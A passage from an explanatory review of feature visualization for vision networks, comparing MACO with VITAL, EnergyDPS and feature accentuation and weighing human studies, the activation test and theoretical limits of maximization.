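The second task favored VITAL, though, because participants compared each image with the image patches that most activated the neuron, and VITAL had been optimized to match the activations of such patches. MACO does not use these patches. The free descriptions are better evidence of readability, since participants saw neither a photograph nor a class name.

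Görgün and colleagues also ran a smaller study with 42 people, based on the 2023 task with covered photographs. Here the differences shrank:

| Unit in ResNet50 | VITAL | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classes | 100% | 92.86% | 90.48% |
| Inner neurons | 95.24% | 88.89% | 87.30% |

For output classes, MACO and the Fourier method scored the equivalent of 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42. With so few answers and scores so close to the maximum, this study neither confirms nor refutes the larger advantage MACO had in 2023.

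VITAL's images are much easier to recognize, but some of what they show comes from the reference photographs. When the team added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy in classifying the generated images fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, while ResNet50's own accuracy stayed at 99.93%. So the choice of photographs can change the generated image considerably without affecting whether the network classifies it correctly.

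The photographs can also bring in things that merely accompany the cause of an activation, which is the problem that optimization was supposed to avoid. VITAL reduces this for inner neurons by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, but the standard version for classes has no weighting. When the team added it for agaric, a kind of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe the choice as a trade-off between an image that is easy to understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The impressive class results in the table come from the version without weighting.

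MACO takes only an average spectrum from photographs. It is also somewhat faster than VITAL, taking 23 to 28 seconds per image compared with about 40. VITAL takes two to three minutes per image for inner neurons.

### Images from a diffusion model

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, introduces a method called EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS also nudges the picture towards a higher activation of the chosen unit. In theory the results follow the distribution

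q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β·s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the diffusion model is to produce image x, s(x) is the unit's activation and β sets the strength of the nudge. At β = 0 the unit has no influence. The argument for this approach is that the single image that maximizes an objective may be extreme and unrepresentative, while a sample of likely images gives a better idea of what usually activates the unit.

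The developers used a variant of a sparse autoencoder to obtain 100 features of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. Raters saw four images per feature, without knowing the method, and scored how clearly the images shared a concept from 1 to 4. The reported human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for the method labelled MACO. Two AI models gave the same ranking.

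The human result depends heavily on one person:

| Rater | MACO | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 2.73 |

The reported averages match the scores of the first three raters alone. Including the fourth rater changes them to about 2.88 and 2.02. Leaving out the third rater shrinks the gap between the averages from roughly 0.9 to 0.3. All four raters preferred EnergyDPS, but three of them only modestly.

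A more serious problem is that the baseline may not have been MACO. The paper's appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimizes pixels directly for 1,000 steps, with no mention of fixed magnitudes or phases. If the description is accurate, the developers compared EnergyDPS with something closer to the pixel method that MACO had beaten in 2023. They also report that the baseline's images often had high-frequency artifacts, which MACO's constraint should limit. Until someone repeats the test with the original code, it provides little evidence about MACO.

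EnergyDPS also has the weakness of all learned priors. When its developers tested this by substituting a diffusion model trained only on faces, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They concluded that a narrow prior can distort the explanation.

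## How do researchers use MACO, and do its images explain the network?

Most of the tests so far used class logits, where the class each unit should detect is known. But researchers mostly use MACO on units inside a network, which have no labels to check the images against.

### Uses in the original paper

The simplest use of MACO is to visualize single channels. Fel and colleagues maximized the activation of individual channels from blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT to see what the network responds to at different depths.

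A second use, feature inversion, begins with a photograph x₀. One saves the activations f_ℓ(x₀) that it produces at some layer ℓ, then searches for a new image that produces similar ones:

L(x) = similarity( f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x₀) )

Details of the photograph that reappear in the new image must have survived as far as layer ℓ. The network may have already discarded details that are missing or garbled. Fel and colleagues did this for the second-to-last layer of a ViT. But MACO gives the new image the average magnitudes of many photographs, not those of x₀, so a difference in texture or contrast may come from MACO rather than the network.

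The third use is to draw concepts. CRAFT, an earlier method that Fel also worked on, collects the activations of many image crops in a matrix A, with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then splits the matrix in two by non-negative matrix factorization:

A ≈ U·W, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W is a concept, meaning a direction in activation space, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose a layer has three neurons and CRAFT finds the concepts (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 2) then contains one unit of each. Because concepts cannot cancel each other, they often correspond to parts of objects.

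CRAFT doesn't show what a concept looks like. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the solution to this problem. MACO optimizes an image so that its activations match the concept's direction. Fel and colleagues used MACO to visualize the most important concepts of a ResNet50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and published the images on a website called Lens. The site shows a mosaic of the real image crops that activate the concept most beside each MACO image.

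The crops are easy to recognize but, like the photographs of dogs on grass, may all share something irrelevant. The drawings should avoid this problem but can be hard to read. Fel and colleagues expect the drawings to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to see in the crops what one already believes. That is plausible, but their human study tested only class logits, so it doesn't show whether Lens has this effect.

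### Later uses

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) uses MACO for illustration. The researchers extracted 10,000 features from a network, found 30 "meta-features" among them, and drew each one, in order from simplest to most complex.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth, Fel and colleagues (2025) used MACO to compare networks. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT, with a shared dictionary of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the autoencoder encodes one model's activations and has to reconstruct those of all three. Each dictionary entry therefore refers to the same concept in every model, and MACO can draw that concept once per model.

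The drawings suggested some differences between the models. DinoV2's versions of simple concepts such as curves were larger than those of the other two models. For a concept the team called "brown grass", heat maps on photographs highlighted grass, but some models' drawings also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues took this as a sign that animals influence the concept too. This is a good hypothesis, but they report no test of it, such as adding and removing birds in photographs of grass.

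*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents TEXTER, a method that uses MACO's images to explain a classifier's decisions in words. TEXTER finds the six neurons that contributed most to the classifier's decision about a photograph, then uses MACO to generate one image that activates all six. It maps the classifier's features for that image to those of CLIP, an image-text model, and selects the closest of 130 candidate descriptions. For a photograph of a water snake misclassified as a stick insect, TEXTER returned phrases such as "slender antennae". The researchers concluded that the classifier had mistaken twigs for an insect's limbs.

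They also checked whether each classifier gave the MACO image the same label as the original photograph, using 1,000 photographs. They did this with the classifier's own neurons and again with units from a sparse autoencoder:

| Classifier | Own neurons | Autoencoder units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

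On the two transformers, MACO's images were nearly useless for the networks' own neurons and very good for the autoencoder's units, so the choice of unit can matter more than the visualization method. This fits the suggestion by Ghiasi and colleagues that some parts of a ViT represent too many concepts in too few dimensions. But a matching label doesn't mean that the network responds to the MACO image and the photograph in the same way. Even with the autoencoder, the cosine similarity between the ViT's full sets of logits for the two images was only 0.44, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

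The text explanations need more caution. Yamauchi and colleagues scored them mainly by how well they matched TEXTER's own MACO images, which favours TEXTER over other methods, and the margins were small. The way MACO generates images may also affect the text. For a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the two transformers produced phrases about pairs of birds, such as "mating display". The team inferred that transformers use information about relations between objects, but MACO's random crops may instead have led the optimizer to draw the bird twice.

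In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used optimization techniques from the MACO paper to find which pairs of neurons in Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet, the network in the 2017 essay) can be active together. The images themselves were secondary. Two neurons that respond to stripes in opposite orientations were rarely active together in photographs, and they were also hard to activate together through optimization. Other pairs were also rarely active together in photographs, but optimization could activate both neurons. This is an advantage of optimization, because photographs alone could not have separated these cases.

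### Do photographs explain a unit better?

A practical objection to feature visualization is that real photographs may better help people understand what activates a unit. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this before MACO existed. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in that study saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Synthetic images helped them do better than chance, but natural images helped significantly more.

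Fel and colleagues acknowledge this result. They suggest that earlier visualizations did badly because they looked unrealistic and because people used them on their own, and they describe MACO as a first step towards more realistic images. Their human study does not answer the objection, because it had no group that saw photographs.

### The activation test

Geirhos and colleagues raised the deeper worry that a network may process a visualization quite differently from a photograph. If a visualization activates the "cat" logit through a path in the network that no photograph of a cat uses, it is a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats.

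To test this, they made ten visualizations for each of ten ImageNet classes, using the last layer of Inception-V1. At every layer, they measured how strongly the activations for a visualization correlated with those for photographs of its class. They then put the result on a scale:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A visualization scores 1 if the network processes it like a photograph of its class, and 0 if it has no more in common with those photographs than a photograph of another class does.

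The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers would be acceptable, since a drawing of a cat need not have the same colours and edges as a photograph, but they continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail, using photographs from NINCO, a dataset whose classes do not appear in ImageNet. Pairs of NINCO photographs from the same class still had much more similar activations than the visualizations and photographs did, except in the last few layers.

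All of these visualizations came from the Fourier method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test for every new method. They cite MACO but did not test it, and no one else appears to have published results of the test on MACO.

Some indirect evidence suggests that MACO would do better. In the 2023 benchmark, it beat the Fourier method on plausibility scores, which also compare activations in intermediate layers. But that benchmark doesn't report how close photographs of the same class, or of different classes, are to one another. Without these two reference points, we can't tell whether MACO would score 0.2 or 0.9. The test would take few resources to run, and its absence is the largest gap in the evidence on MACO.

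A good score would not show that an image explains a unit, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all the cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well, but it could lead people to think wrongly that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about the limits of feature visualization. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every image a value between 0 and 1. They suppose that a perfect method finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports both values, and they ask whether a user can then predict the activation for a new image.

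A user who guesses the midpoint between the two values will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network.

The proof uses pairs of functions like these, where x is a single number from 0 to 1:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
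| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ is at its maximum, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. By a second theorem, the user can't be sure of telling whether a new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are functions so simple that two points determine them, such as a straight line with one input.

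Neither theorem strictly covers MACO. Both assume exact extremes over all possible images, whereas MACO searches only images with one fixed spectrum, averages over random crops, and may stop at a local peak. Even so, two units can have the same peak among the images MACO is allowed to make and still respond differently to photographs, almost all of which have a different spectrum. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their results extend to many variations on maximization, including the use of top-activating photographs as explanations, so the results are no reason to prefer photographs to MACO.

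The theorem is limited because it concerns only guarantees. It shows that almost every function has a misleading partner, but not that training often produces one. Whether it does is an open problem, according to Geirhos and colleagues. People in the studies by Borowski's and Fel's teams did predict activations better than can be guaranteed under the theorem, which is possible if visualizations of real units are usually not misleading. Preliminary evidence also suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 units of Inception-V1, those where the first steps of gradient ascent kept a steadier direction were easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and interpretability), but a second measure of simplicity showed no such link.

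Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: building networks with simpler structure or abandoning pure maximization. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, and EnergyDPS, from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, partly take the second approach. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations misleading, so they advise against relying on visualizations to audit another party's model.

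### What the fixed spectrum can hide

Fel and colleagues say that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. Their concession about unnatural spectra applies particularly to images meant to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network relies on but shouldn't.

A simple case shows how much the constraint can hide. Suppose a unit just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Leaving out the crops, its activation for a MACO image is, up to a constant factor,

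f = Σ_k a_k · r_k · cos(φ_k − θ_k)

Here r_k and φ_k are the image's magnitude and phase at frequency k, as before, and a_k and θ_k are the magnitude and phase of the unit's own weights. MACO can change only φ_k, and the best choice is φ_k = θ_k at every frequency, whatever the values of a_k. The finished image therefore matches the unit's phases but doesn't show which frequencies the unit responds to most strongly. If two units had the same phases, MACO would draw the same image for both, even if one responded almost entirely to fine grain and the other almost entirely to broad shapes.

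Real units are more complicated, and a MACO image can concentrate fine detail in one place if the unit responds to it there. But the example shows the kind of feature MACO is most likely to hide. If a classifier had learned to recognize a class by the noise of a particular camera, MACO could not make that noise stronger than it is in an average photograph, and a viewer would probably miss it, whereas the Fourier method could exaggerate it. The network may use some of the high-frequency content that MACO removes as an artifact.

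### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024), by Hamblin, Fel and others, offers a partial answer to the activation test. The method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. It maximizes

f(τ(x)) − λ · ‖f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖

The second term penalizes differences between the image's activations and the photograph's in an early layer ℓ. Both images get the same random crop and noise τ. If λ is too large, nothing visible changes, and if it is too small, new objects appear all over the picture. In one example, Inception-V1 had labelled a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating the "truck" logit suggested that the network had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of a truck.

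The team ran a version of the activation test on 1,751 accentuated photographs from 50 classes. The accentuated images passed, and on average their activations correlated more strongly with those of other photographs of the class than the original photographs' activations did. Conventional visualizations again did badly.

The method has an advantage on this test because it starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and is penalized for moving away from it. It is also narrower in scope, since an accentuated image shows why a unit responds to one photograph, while MACO is meant to show what the unit responds to in general. Accentuation can also mislead by adding features that the network did not detect in the original photograph. For example, bus-like features appeared when the team accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana. The team recommends adding a mask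 that hides regions where the unit was not originally active.

They also compared accentuated images with photographs as explanations, in an experiment with just under 300 people and 50 units of Inception-V1. Participants had to pick which of two similar images activated a unit more:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Units where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Top-activating photograph | 55.9% | 14 |
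| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 22 |

The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but all three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The set-up also worked against the photographs, because for each unit the team deliberately chose an image to explain that was unlike the top-activating photograph. The result shows that accentuation can help with unusual cases, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding in favour of photographs.

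The team tried MACO inside their method, with the magnitudes fixed to those of the starting photograph instead of the ImageNet average. The results were slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with the Fourier method, so they called MACO "over-constrained" in this setting and used the Fourier method for the rest of the paper. This is probably because exaggerating a feature usually requires extra energy at some frequencies, which MACO's fixed magnitudes prevent. They compared the results by eye on Inception-V1, an older network on which the Fourier method already works well, and they still consider MACO suitable for deeper models.
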